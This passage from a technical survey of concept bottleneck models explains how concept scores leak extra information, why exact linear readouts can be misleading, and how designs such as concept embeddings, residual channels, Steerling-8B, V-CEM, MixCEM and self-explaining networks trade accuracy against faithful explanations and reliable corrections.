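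With 2,500 random strings of letters in place of the concepts, the linear models still classified more than 85% of images correctly on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Terms from Roman law worked just as well. With the random strings, the explanation of a prediction would list arithmetically correct contributions from nonsense words.

The number of concepts determines how much the product can express. With d features, m classes and k concepts, the product has rank at most k, where the rank is the number of independent directions in a matrix. Since only the differences between class totals matter, a linear classifier never needs a rank above m − 1. If the encoder's weights are free to vary, the model can therefore reproduce any linear classifier, including its probabilities, when

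k ≥ min(m − 1, d)

For 100 classes, 99 concepts are enough, regardless of the number of features. But the builder usually fixes the encoder before training the head, so the head can use only the directions that the encoder provides. To reproduce every possible classifier, a fixed encoder needs d independent directions, and therefore at least d concepts. The head can then invert the encoder and apply any weights to the original features. Fewer concepts are enough if the features lie in a subspace of r < d dimensions. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that r random directions are then generally enough to recover the features exactly.

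ResNet-50, the image network in the ImageNet100 test, normally outputs 2,048 features, so 2,500 strings are enough in number to span the feature space, but their directions may not all be independent. Tapli and colleagues trained the scores to match similarities between text and image embeddings, and a perfectly fitted linear encoder can have no more independent directions than those embeddings have dimensions. This may be one reason the linear models stayed below the 91.3% accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the features.

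Concept scores can still be correct when the model collapses into a single matrix. A linear encoder may recognise black wings very well, and its list of contributions is then as meaningful as any other encoder's. However, the linearity problem undermines the use of accuracy as evidence for the concepts, since a model with random strings can score the same as one with well-chosen concepts.

To fix this, Tapli and colleagues put a ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero, between two layers of the encoder. Accuracy on ImageNet100 then fell by about 25 points, from 85.5% with relevant concepts to roughly 60% with irrelevant ones, while guessing would give 1%. The ReLU prevents the two matrices from merging, but much information still passes through scores with meaningless names.

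The model from Tapli and colleagues also learns to imitate the outputs of the classifier trained directly on the features. This raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5%, but they acknowledge that the gain may come from leakage and needs further testing.

Anyone who builds a concept model can run the random-string test. The random set should contain as many concepts as the real one, because more concepts let more information through. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, Schmalwasser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily with the number of random directions, and that several published methods with named concepts did only slightly better than the same number of random directions. If the real concepts barely beat the random ones, the model's accuracy is almost no evidence of whether the real concepts are relevant.

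Tapli and colleagues also propose a check to run before training. For each image, they convert the 100 strongest concept similarities into probabilities and compute their entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum of 4.61 when all 100 are equal. On ImageNet100, the average entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. The difference was much smaller on the bird data, where the average was 4.31 for the annotated attributes and 4.49 for Roman law. The check can expose an irrelevant concept set, but it cannot show that a relevant one is enough to tell classes apart, because crows and ravens could both strongly match the same few concepts.

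### Penalising the extra information

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* traces leakage to the training objective. The concept loss rewards a score for containing the information needed to predict its concept, but does not penalise it for containing other information. In principle, one real number could encode the whole image and still predict the concept perfectly.

The paper's Minimal Concept Bottleneck Models add the missing penalty. Ideally, once someone knows whether a bird has black wings, the image should reveal nothing further about the black-wings score. In symbols, I(zⱼ; x | cⱼ) = 0, where zⱼ is the score and cⱼ the true concept. The model adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score and compares the resulting distribution with a fixed target distribution for that concept. For a yes/no concept, the penalty comes down to

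γ · ½ (average score for the image − target)²

The target is +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, so the penalty pulls all black-winged birds towards the same score. The weight γ sets how strong this pull is.

The noise hides the small differences that remain. If the average score is 3.1 for crows and 2.9 for ravens, a head given one noisy score picks the right species only about 54% of the time. But if 112 concepts all differed by this much, with independent noise, the head could combine them and be right more than 85% of the time.

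The paper tests the method on five datasets after leaving out some attributes. It measures the extra information in the scores by how much they reduce uncertainty about an omitted attribute, beyond what the true concepts reveal. The table compares an ordinary soft concept model with one trained under the strongest penalty.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, penalised | Extra information, ordinary | Extra information, penalised |
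|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 99.9% | 24.9% | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| Shapes3D | 100.0% | 30.1% | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.8% | 70.5% | 18.5% | 17.6% |
| CUB birds | 77.6% | 73.5% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| AwA2 animals | 91.1% | 88.7% | 1.4% | 0.7% |

MPI3D and Shapes3D contain images of simple objects, and the model has to name the object's shape from concepts that carry little information about it. On MPI3D, the ordinary concept model matched the black-box network's accuracy almost exactly, but a model with hard scores reached only 24.2%. Matching a black box therefore does not show that the concepts are sufficient for the task.

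The penalty worked less well on natural images. It removed hardly any of the measured extra information on CIFAR-10, and the reduction on the birds was within the reported variation between runs. The measure can also exclude the leakage that matters most. With a weak penalty on Shapes3D, leakage accounted for only 2.5% of the uncertainty about the omitted attributes, but accuracy stayed at 100%. Those attributes were the colours of the floor and walls, so the measure did not include the information in the scores about the shape itself.

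Concept accuracy barely changed in any of these comparisons. On CIFAR-10 it was 84.8% for both the ordinary and the strongly penalised model, and on the bird dataset it fell from 96.3% to 95.8%. A builder therefore cannot detect this kind of leakage by checking whether the rounded concept predictions are correct.

With a weak or moderate penalty, correcting concepts generally reduced the error more than in the other models, except on the animal data, where all methods did about equally well. In ordinary models, correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error because it removed information that the head used. The builder still has to choose γ, and a stronger penalty usually lowers accuracy.

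### Choosing a remedy

If the nonlinear head on true concepts is much less accurate than the reference, the model needs more information, and adding a named concept changes the explanation least. The head's errors can suggest which concept to add. If it confuses crows with ravens, an ornithologist can say what separates them, and annotators can label the wedge-shaped tail. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work by Cheng and Bernstein, who chose pairs of examples and asked crowdworkers for features that distinguish them. Splitting an existing concept can also help. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest examining concepts whose soft scores predict the label much better than their hard ones, since an expert may recognise a finer distinction in the soft scores.

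A useful new concept should raise the accuracy of the head trained on true concepts. If only the soft model improves, the evidence is weaker, because any extra score can carry leaked information. The explanation is still a sum, but with 200 species each new concept adds 200 weights to audit and another contribution to every prediction. Tapli and colleagues use a penalty that pushes many of the head's weights to zero, which shortens the lists of weights and contributions.

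Annotation is the main expense, and replacing it with automatic labels is risky. When Schmalwasser and colleagues used an object detector to label the concepts in their synthetic images, it often missed concepts that were present. The encoder trained on these labels had a concept accuracy of 85%, but applying the true rule to its scores gave the correct class label only 4% of the time, compared with about 3% for guessing. Checking a sample of the automatic labels by hand before training, especially for concepts that are present, would reveal these omissions.

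If the nonlinear head clearly beats the linear one on true concepts, adding a few named products of concepts may close the gap while keeping the explanation a sum. A general nonlinear head also uses only the concept scores, so people can still correct them, but its predictions no longer come with a list of contributions. With such a head, a red crown may have a positive effect for a bird with a plain breast and a negative effect for one with a streaked breast, and a user has to try combinations to find this out. In the invented example, making the head nonlinear could recover about 5 of the 20 lost points, and adding concepts could recover up to 8.

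When concept errors dominate, the builder should improve the encoder or its annotations, which leaves the linear explanation unchanged. Predicting the concepts in sequence can help if they are strongly related, but it complicates corrections because correcting one concept should also change the predictions for related ones. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes how Havasi and colleagues handle this with a sampling procedure, which makes it harder for a user to trace how one correction changed the label.

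When a soft model beats the true-concept ceiling, the builder has to decide what the explanation is for. If each contribution must reflect only the named concept, the builder should use hard scores or an information penalty and accept lower accuracy. If accuracy matters more, the builder can keep the soft scores but should tell users that "black wings: 0.91" may contain evidence about the species unrelated to wings. When no one can name the missing information, or annotating it would be too expensive, a separate path for it at least makes its presence explicit.

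## Passing extra information through concept embeddings and residual channels

Information outside the named concepts can reach the label in two ways. One design represents each concept as a vector instead of a single score, which lets it hold details that one number would lose. The other keeps the scores and adds a residual, a separate term that depends directly on the input. Both designs often recover most of the accuracy lost to the bottleneck, but they differ in how much of the linear explanation they preserve and in how well the model responds to corrections.

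### How a concept embedding model works

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, introduced the vector design. An image network first turns the photograph x into a list of features h. For each concept j, two small layers then turn h into two vectors of m numbers each:

c⁺ⱼ = a(W⁺ⱼh + b⁺ⱼ)  and  c⁻ⱼ = a(W⁻ⱼh + b⁻ⱼ)

The function a leaves positive values unchanged and shrinks negative ones. The vector c⁺ⱼ represents the concept as present in this photograph, and c⁻ⱼ represents it as absent. The model computes both vectors for every photograph, whether or not the concept is present.

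A scoring function takes the two vectors and outputs the probability that the concept is present:

pⱼ = σ(v · [c⁺ⱼ, c⁻ⱼ] + b)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, and v and b are the same for all concepts. Sharing them saves parameters, and it means that the vectors for wings, bellies and beaks must all encode presence in the same way. The concept embedding is a mixture of the two vectors, weighted by the probability:

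ĉⱼ = pⱼc⁺ⱼ + (1 − pⱼ)c⁻ⱼ

The model concatenates the k mixed vectors and passes them to the task head, normally a single linear layer. With 112 bird concepts and 16 numbers per vector, the head receives 1,792 numbers instead of 112. Training minimises the label loss plus a weighted concept loss on the probabilities, as in an ordinary joint model.

To correct a concept, a user sets pⱼ to 1 or 0, so that the head receives only c⁺ⱼ or only c⁻ⱼ. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues prepare the model for this with RandInt, a training procedure that randomly replaces each predicted probability with the true value a quarter of the time. When this happens for a concept that is present, the mixture consists only of c⁺ⱼ, so the label loss updates that vector and leaves c⁻ⱼ unchanged.

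### What the embeddings gain

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared five kinds of model, all with a linear final layer, on three synthetic tasks and two image datasets. The hybrid model in the table adds unlabelled units to ordinary concept scores, and its final layer receives as many numbers as the embedding model's. The figures are mean test accuracies, in per cent, over five random seeds.

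| Task | Hard scores | Soft scores | Hybrid | Concept embeddings | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 51.3 | 51.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| Trigonometry | 77.8 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 98.4 | 98.5 |
| Dot | 48.0 | 48.2 | 96.7 | 97.1 | 97.6 |
| CUB birds | 67.1 | 73.0 | 70.7 | 77.1 | 73.4 |
| CelebA faces | 24.2 | 25.1 | 30.2 | 30.6 | 26.8 |

In the exclusive-or task, a linear head could get three of the four cases right, but the scalar models perform at chance because training minimises cross-entropy rather than the number of errors. When the four cases are equally common, a linear head reaches its lowest cross-entropy with zero weights and a predicted probability of 0.5 for every example.

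The other two synthetic tasks have incomplete concepts. In the trigonometry task, the label is whether the sum of two random numbers is positive, and the relevant concepts are the signs of those numbers. If the signs differ, the sum is equally likely to be positive or negative, so a model that sees only the true concepts can reach at most 75% accuracy. Soft scores reach 98.4% because they also encode how large each number is. One leaky score per concept therefore carries enough information for this task without a vector.

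In the Dot task, the label is whether two random arrows in a plane are less than 90 degrees apart, and each concept indicates which side of a fixed line one of the arrows is on. Predicting the label from the true concepts alone again gives at most 75% accuracy. The embedding model scores 22 points higher, so its vectors must carry information about the arrows that the concepts leave out.

The CelebA task has 256 classes, one for each combination of eight facial attributes, but only six of the attributes serve as concepts. Embeddings improve on soft scores by 5.5 points. They also beat the network without concepts on both image datasets, but that network did not have the concept annotations, so the comparison favors the embedding model.

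In another experiment on the birds, accuracy depended little on the choice of concepts. With a random quarter of the annotations, 28 concepts instead of 112, the embedding model classified 76.8% of the photographs correctly and the hybrid model 77.2%. Linear probes could also recover most of the omitted concepts from the embeddings. A builder can therefore skip much of the annotation.

On both image datasets, performance levelled off when each concept's vector had about 8 to 16 numbers. The extra layers added less than 10% to the time for one pass through the training data.

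Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also tested whether a concept's vector represents that concept. Their concept alignment score groups images by their vectors for one concept and measures how consistently the images in each group share its true label. On CUB, concept embeddings scored 86.1 and the scalar models about 81, but the network without concept training scored 82.1. The majority-voted labels probably explain that network's score, so the alignment score has the same weakness on CUB as concept accuracy.

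The embedding and hybrid models differ more in how they respond to concept corrections than in their accuracy without them. Correcting randomly chosen concepts raised the embedding model's accuracy substantially but barely changed the hybrid's, because the hybrid's head can rely on unlabelled units that corrections don't change. On the bird dataset, however, soft-score models with independently trained parts tended to gain more from accurate corrections than the embedding model did, while the embedding model gained much more on CelebA, where information is missing.

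The embedding model also tolerated a few wrong corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that even the vector for the wrong state carries useful information about the image. This limits the harm from users' mistakes, but it also means a correction leaves much of the original information in place.

### Why a linear layer over embeddings is not a linear readout

The task head of a concept embedding model is linear, so its class totals look familiar:

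zᵢ = bᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · ĉⱼ

But wᵢⱼ is now a list of m weights, one for each number in the concept's vector, and those numbers have no names. An ornithologist couldn't interpret a weight of 0.7 on the fifth number of the black-wings vector.

Adding up the m products within each concept gives one contribution per concept, wᵢⱼ · ĉⱼ, and these contributions plus the bias equal the total exactly. Substituting the mixture for ĉⱼ shows what they consist of:

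zᵢ = [bᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · c⁻ⱼ(x)] + Σⱼ pⱼ[wᵢⱼ · (c⁺ⱼ(x) − c⁻ⱼ(x))]

The second part is a weighted sum of the concept probabilities, but both brackets contain vectors that the network computes from the photograph, so the formula is a linear readout whose bias and weights depend on the sample.

In an invented example, each concept vector has two numbers. For crow's margin over gull, the head gives the two numbers in the black-wings vector weights of 1 and 2. The scoring function uses only the first number of each vector and gives black wings a probability of 0.9 in both photographs.

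| | Photograph A | Photograph B |
|---|---|---|
| "Present" vector | (1.5, 0.4) | (1.5, −0.6) |
| "Absent" vector | (−0.5, 0.2) | (−0.5, 0.2) |
| Probability of black wings | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Mixed vector | (1.30, 0.38) | (1.30, −0.52) |
| Contribution to crow's margin | 2.06 | 0.26 |
| Weight on the probability | 2.40 | 0.40 |

If everything else contributes −1.00 to the margin, the model labels photograph A a crow and photograph B a gull. The user sees the same probability of black wings for both. The labels differ because of the second number in the "present" vector, which might encode the background, the beak or the species itself.

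The formula lets a user calculate the effect of a correction in advance. Changing the probability in photograph A from 0.9 to 0 lowers crow's margin by 0.9 × 2.40 = 2.16, while the same change in photograph B lowers it by only 0.36. But the user cannot recover a single weight for black wings that applies to all photographs, or tell how much of the 2.06 comes from the wings being black.

Exclusive-or shows how the embeddings overcome the limits of a linear head. The label equals c₁(1 − 2c₂) + c₂, where c₁ is the red crown and c₂ the streaked breast. A network can compute this by giving the crown a weight of +1 when the breast is plain and −1 when it is streaked. The final layer is still linear, but the crown's vector must also carry information about the breast. For a bird with both marks, a list of concept contributions would show the crown counting against the first species, but not that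 the streaked breast is the reason.

Training on labels and concepts does not fully determine which concept gets credit for the extra information. In a two-class model, a network could add 1 to the margin through both black-wings vectors and subtract 1 through both white-belly vectors. If it made these changes along directions that the scoring function ignores, every concept probability, prediction and effect of a correction would stay the same, but the list of contributions would change.

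The problem disappears if the vectors are the same for every input, because wᵢⱼ · (c⁺ⱼ − c⁻ⱼ) is then a fixed number and the model has ordinary global weights. Other designs keep the input-dependent vectors but use them to compute one explicit weight per concept, which is at least easier to display.

### Adding a residual to a readable score

A residual leaves the concept scores and their weights unchanged and puts information that has no named concept in a separate term. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) treats the ordinary bottleneck as the special case where the residual has size zero.

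Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) build the hybrid model in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* from a trained image network that turns each image into a feature vector h. For each concept, they take 50 pairs of images with and without the concept and find the direction in feature space that best separates them. The concept score is the position of h along that direction. A linear head with a penalty on large weights then predicts the label from the scores.

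After training this head, they freeze it and fit a second linear function to the features, so that the two together predict the label as well as possible:

z = (Wc + b) + (Rh + r)

The first bracket is an ordinary linear readout, and the second is the residual. Because the concept part comes first and stays fixed, a user can drop the residual and see what the named concepts predict on their own.

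On CIFAR-100, the original network classified 70.1% of images correctly, the concept part alone 52.0%, and the hybrid 68.0%. On the bird images, the original reached 61.2% and the concept part alone 58.8%, which the residual raised to 61.0%. The concept part alone also improved on CIFAR-100, from 52.0% to 60.0%, when Yuksekgonul and colleagues replaced its 170 named concepts with 527 from a public knowledge graph. Some of that gain may come from the number of directions rather than their meaning, as the random-string tests in the previous section suggest.

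The hybrid's accuracy says nothing about the quality of the concepts, because the linearity problem applies here too. With scores c = Ch, the class totals apart from the constants are

z = (WC + R)h

Whatever C contains, setting R = M − WC reproduces the best linear classifier M on the features.

The size and direction of the residual matter more. In the crow example from the first section, the concepts gave crow a margin of 1.20. A residual of −1.50 would change the label to gull, and the explanation would list reasons for crow, followed by a larger number not tied to any named concept. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that their residual mostly changed predictions when the concept part was wrong, and seldom when it was confident. They warn that the residual may dominate when the concepts are insufficient, and propose that future work limit it explicitly.

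Corrections affect only the concept part, so the hybrid has the weakness Koh and colleagues expected of side channels. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) tested this design on datasets where simple post-hoc models responded poorly to corrections. The residual improved accuracy slightly but did not make corrections noticeably more effective.

Some versions join the scores and features into one input for a single linear layer. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes this as reducing faithfulness to the bottleneck. The formula for the class totals is the same as before, but if the builder fits all the weights together, the model can use the features to predict what it could have predicted from the concepts. Fitting the concept part first lets the concepts account for as much of the label as they can before the features are added.

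### Steerling-8B

The largest model of this kind is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. It is a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked words and word pieces, known as tokens. In the technical report, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write the score of each possible output token y as

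ℓ(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is the residual. The concepts are topics or styles such as Mediterranean cuisine, gradient descent or a formal tone. No existing concept library was large enough, so the team built an annotation pipeline that extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and labelled over a trillion tokens of training text.

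A concept module sits between the main network and the output layer. It splits the network's internal vector h into a part for the 33,000 known concepts, a part for about 100,000 "discovered" concepts that the model learns without labels, and a residual. In its software documentation, Guide Labs describes the known part as a weighted sum of learned concept vectors that includes only the strongest concepts for each token.

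This use of vectors preserves a linear readout. If concept c has the vector e_c and the strength a_c, and the output layer has the weights W_y for token y, then

φ_c(y) = a_c(e_c · W_y)

The vector e_c is the same for every text, so e_c · W_y is a global weight, and only the concept's strength changes with the input. A user could in principle look up how "Mediterranean cuisine" affects the word "olive" before the model has processed any text, which is impossible in a concept embedding model.

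The residual makes the module much less restrictive than a bottleneck. According to the step-by-step account of the computation by Barbiero, the model subtracts the concept information from the internal vector and later adds it back. If k is the known part and u the discovered part, the residual is h − k − u, and the sum is

k + u + (h − k − u) = h

On this account, the output layer receives the same vector it would without the module, unless someone edits a concept. The breakdown is exact, but it would be equally exact if the concepts explained almost nothing, so the training losses have to move the prediction into the concept parts. The claim in Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* that the module "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts" is therefore too strong.

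Madsen and colleagues require an interpretable model's concepts to account for a minimum share of the prediction, and they require the model to report the residual. They also distinguish a concept's effect from its description. For example, a variable named "sports" may also encode gender, which is leakage. The list still correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the variable, but the variable's name is incomplete, and exact arithmetic cannot reveal that.

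According to Guide Labs' release announcement for *Steerling-8B* (2026), the concept module contributes over 84% of token scores on held-out text. That figure appears to combine known and discovered concepts, so the share from concepts with human-supplied names may be much lower. Shares of token scores can also mislead, because raising every token's score by the same amount counts as a contribution but doesn't change any token's probability.

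Removing the residual is a better test. Guide Labs did this on several standard benchmarks and found only a small effect on performance, which suggests that the residual matters little for those tasks. But the test kept the discovered concepts, and removing those too would show how well the model performs with the named concepts alone.

The concept module seems to reduce accuracy only modestly. The team trained models with and without it over a thousandfold range of training compute, and the module raised the loss slightly, by an amount that did not grow with scale. This comparison is more informative than the one with other companies' models, which differ in data and training. In that comparison, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary of the technical report, gives Steerling-8B an average of 51.6 on seven benchmarks. LLaMA2 7B averages 48.2 and LLaDA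 8B averages 61.8, each with about twice Steerling-8B's training compute. All of these results come from the developer.

### Why corrections fail on unusual inputs

Correcting a concept in a concept embedding model changes its probability pⱼ, but the concept's two vectors still come from the photograph. If the photograph is noisy, blurred or otherwise unlike the training data, the image network may produce features that never occurred in training, and both vectors can be wrong. Setting pⱼ to 1 then passes a wrong "present" vector to the head. Correcting every concept does not solve this, because each correction only chooses between two wrong vectors.

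In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) named this failure leakage poisoning. They corrupted test images with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, and then corrected randomly chosen concepts. With ordinary concept scores, accuracy after correcting every concept was the same on clean and noisy images, because the head received the same numbers in both cases. Concept embedding models remained much less accurate on the noisy images even then. Residuals have the same weakness, because correcting a concept doesn't change them.

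They propose a minimum standard for corrections. After a user corrects some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that receives only those corrected values. An ordinary bottleneck can meet this standard on unusual inputs, but missing concepts still limit its accuracy. To exceed that limit after corrections, a model needs additional information from the image, which may be wrong when the image is unusual.

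### Using fixed vectors for corrected concepts

V-CEM, a variational version of the concept embedding model, removes the image's influence when a user corrects a concept. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *V-CEM*, give each concept two learned reference vectors, μ⁺ for present and μ⁻ for absent, which are the same for all inputs. For an uncorrected concept, the model still computes a vector from the image, but training adds a penalty for its distance from the matching reference vector:

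½(‖μ̂(x) − μ‖² + Σσ² − m − Σ log σ²)

Here μ̂(x) is the average vector for the image, μ is the reference vector, and σ² is the variance of the random noise that the model adds to each of the m numbers. The penalty is zero when the average equals the reference and every variance is 1. It resembles the information penalty in the previous section, which pulls each score towards a fixed target, but here the model learns the target vectors.

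When a user corrects a concept, V-CEM replaces the whole vector with μ⁺ or μ⁻. The penalty weight controls how closely the uncorrected vectors follow these references. With a weight of zero, the model behaves like an ordinary concept embedding model, and a large weight makes it behave like a scalar bottleneck. De Santis and colleagues chose a weight of 0.05. The table gives test accuracy on ordinary inputs, in per cent.

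| Dataset | Black box | Scores with linear head | Concept embeddings | V-CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Addition | 67.6 | 44.2 | 69.8 | 73.1 |
| CelebA | 64.7 | 49.8 | 64.5 | 64.5 |
| CEBaB reviews | 80.2 | 63.7 | 80.1 | 79.6 |
| IMDB film reviews | 87.0 | 87.3 | 86.8 | 87.9 |

V-CEM keeps the accuracy of concept embeddings on all four datasets. To test corrections, De Santis and colleagues mixed increasing amounts of random noise into the inputs and corrected wrongly predicted concepts. The corrections hardly helped the ordinary embedding model, but they helped V-CEM about as much as they helped the scalar models. The researchers tested no other kind of shift. V-CEM also cannot detect unusual inputs, so a user has to notice the problem before correcting anything.

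They also measured how tightly the vectors for each concept cluster into "present" and "absent" groups, on a scale where 1 means compact, well-separated groups. On the restaurant reviews, the measure was 0.33 for concept embeddings, 0.59 for V-CEM, and 0.70 for scores with a linear head. On CelebA, the corresponding values were 0.32, 0.41, and 0.73, so V-CEM's vectors still vary a good deal within each group there.

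Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues keep some information from the image after a correction, but reduce it when the model is uncertain. In their Mixture of Concept Embeddings Model, or MixCEM, each concept again has two fixed vectors. The model adds a residual vector r(x) to each of them:

c⁺(x) = c̄⁺ + (1 − H(p)) · r⁺(x)

Here c̄⁺ is the fixed "present" vector, and H(p) is the entropy of the predicted concept probability in bits. The formula for the "absent" vector has the same form. At a probability of 0.5 the entropy is 1, so the residual disappears. At 0.9 the model keeps about 53% of the residual, and at 0.99 about 92%. The method relies on the observation that concept predictions were much less certain on noisy images than on clean ones.

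Training also includes a loss for predicting the label from only the fixed vectors and the true concepts, which makes those vectors useful without the residual. The model drops residuals at random during training, and at test time it averages the predictions from 50 random selections of residuals.

To compare the designs on the black-wings example, suppose noise changes the "present" vector from (1.5, 0.4) in photograph A to (0.2, −1.5), and an expert then confirms that the wings are black. Let the fixed vector be (1.5, 0.3) in both V-CEM and MixCEM, and let the predicted probability of black wings be 0.9 on the clean photograph and 0.6 on the noisy one. The table shows how much black wings then contribute to crow's margin.

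| Model | Clean photograph | Noisy photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Single concept score | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Concept embeddings | 2.30 | −2.80 |
| V-CEM | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| MixCEM | 2.21 | 1.96 |

In the ordinary embedding model, confirming the black wings counts as evidence against a crow. MixCEM avoids this here because the encoder's prediction was uncertain. If the encoder had been 99% sure that the wings were not black, MixCEM would have kept most of the residual, and the contribution after the correction would have been −2.40. Confident errors are therefore the main risk for MixCEM. Its probabilities are calibrated after training, but calibration on ordinary images may not hold on unusual ones.

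On clean images, MixCEM performed about as well as concept embeddings. With a quarter of the bird concepts, it reached 74.5%, against 74.4% for embeddings and 56.5% for ordinary scores. With a tenth of the concepts in AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs, MixCEM reached 88.7%, embeddings 90.1% and ordinary scores 76.3%. MixCEM helped most when Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues corrected concepts on noisy animal images, where it improved on concept embeddings by up to about 48%. It met their minimum standard on most datasets. They attribute the exceptions, on CIFAR-10 and briefly on CelebA, to noisy concept labels.

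Without expert corrections, MixCEM's predictions are still vulnerable to noise. With noise in 5% of the pixels, its accuracy on the reduced bird dataset fell to 29.7%, compared with 24.1% for concept embeddings. The gain comes mainly from the expert's corrections, and the expert must still be able to recognise the concepts in the damaged image. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that corrections helped similarly with blurred, downsampled and distorted images, so their evidence is broader than that for V-CEM.

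V-CEM is the safer choice when a user will correct most concepts and wants each correction to have a predictable effect. If the user corrects all of them, the head receives only fixed vectors, so missing concepts again limit accuracy. In the example of crows and ravens with identical concepts, V-CEM could then no longer tell the two species apart. MixCEM can still separate them on a clear photograph, because it keeps some information from the image.

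With a linear head, a corrected concept in V-CEM contributes the same amount to a class total for every image, so a user can list those amounts in advance. Uncorrected concepts in V-CEM still have vectors that depend on the image, as do all concepts in MixCEM unless the model is completely uncertain, so their weights change from one image to the next.

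## Letting the linear weights depend on the sample

In a concept embedding model, each concept's weight depends on the photograph, but a user can find it only by multiplying unnamed vectors. A more direct design has a second network output one weight per concept for each class, so the user can read the weights as they are. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, gave this design a general form. For one class, the total is

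f(x) = w₁(x)c₁(x) + w₂(x)c₂(x) + … + wₖ(x)cₖ(x)

One network computes the scores c and another computes the weights w. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola started from linear regression, which they consider readable because its inputs are measured quantities, each coefficient gives the size and direction of an effect, and the terms add up. They wanted to keep these properties while letting the coefficients adapt to the input. Barbiero lists self-explaining networks among linear models, which fits how they treat a single photograph, and also among mixtures of linear models, which fits how they treat a whole dataset.

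The original networks do not need concept annotations. They learn concept scores from which a decoder can reconstruct the input, with a penalty that keeps most scores near zero. They illustrate each concept with the training images that score highest on it. In all the experiments, the weight network was more complex than the concept encoder, so most of the model's capacity lies in the part that a user cannot interpret.

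### Why an exact sum is not enough

Once the weights can vary freely, the model can reproduce any classifier, whatever its concepts mean. Let f be any target function, such as the total that a black-box network computes for "crow", and let c(x) be any vector of scores that are not all zero. Set

w(x) = f(x) · c(x) / ‖c(x)‖²

where ‖c(x)‖² is the sum of the squared scores. Then

Σⱼ wⱼ(x)cⱼ(x) = f(x) · Σⱼ cⱼ(x)² / ‖c(x)‖² = f(x)

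The sum is exact for every input. With several classes, applying the formula to each class total gives one set of weights per class.

Suppose a black-box network gives crow a margin of 1.20 over gull for the crow photograph from the first section. The table shows two sets of weights that reproduce this margin.

| | Score | Weight from the formula | Contribution | Alternative weight | Contribution |
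|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black wings | 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| White belly | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 6.00 | 1.20 |
| Curved beak | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Total | | | 1.20 | | 1.20 |

In the first explanation, most of the contribution comes from the black wings, and in the second, all of it comes from the belly. If no score is zero, any list of contributions that adds up to 1.20 is possible, because dividing each contribution by its score gives the weight that produces it. If the black-box network had given a margin of −1.20, the formula would have reversed every sign, and the black wings would have been the main evidence for a gull.

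The proof also works for random scores, so an exact readout and high accuracy together don't show whether the concepts play any role in the prediction. A bias that depends on the sample makes it even easier to achieve both without using the concepts, since the network can set every weight to zero and put the whole prediction into the bias. The text classifiers by De Santis and colleagues described in the first section predict a bias for each input, so users should check how large it is before reading the contributions.

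Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that without further constraints, the model is "surely no more interpretable than" any deep network. Debot and Marra make the same point about side channels in general, which typically let a model learn any mapping from input to label regardless of its concept set.

### When a weight describes a local effect

In a linear regression, a weight tells the user how much the output changes when an input changes. In a self-explaining network this is true only if the weight itself hardly changes. With one concept and a single number x as input, the product rule gives

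f′(x) = w(x)c′(x) + w′(x)c(x)

The first term, the weight times the change in the score, is the effect a reader would infer from the readout. The second term comes from the change in the weight, which the readout does not show.

Suppose that w(x) = c(x) = x, so that f(x) = x². At x = 1, the readout lists a score of 1 with a weight of 1, which suggests that the output rises as fast as the score, but the true derivative is 2. If x increases to 1.1, keeping the weight at 1 gives an output of 1.10, while the model outputs 1.21.

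The error can be worse with several concepts. In the exclusive-or example, one species has either a red crown or a streaked breast, and the other has both marks or neither. A network can solve this by giving the crown the weight 1 − c₂ and the breast the weight 1 − c₁, where c₁ is the crown score and c₂ the breast score. The weighted scores then add up to 1 for the first species and 0 for the second. For a bird with both marks, both weights are zero, so the explanation shows no contribution from either mark. Yet without the red crown, the same bird would get a total of 1 and a different label.

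Concept interventions fail in this example too. Suppose the encoder wrongly detects a red crown on a bird that has only a streaked breast. A user sets the crown score to 0, but the network has already computed weights of zero from the photograph, so the total stays at 0 and the label stays wrong. The correction would work if the model recomputed the weights from the corrected scores. In general, the displayed weight correctly predicts the effect of a correction as long as the weights stay fixed.

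The claim that such models are interpretable "locally" therefore extends to slightly different inputs only if the second term of the derivative is small.

### The stability condition and the gradient penalty

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore require the weights to change slowly relative to the concept scores. For every input x₀, there must be a distance δ > 0 and a constant L such that every x within δ of x₀ satisfies

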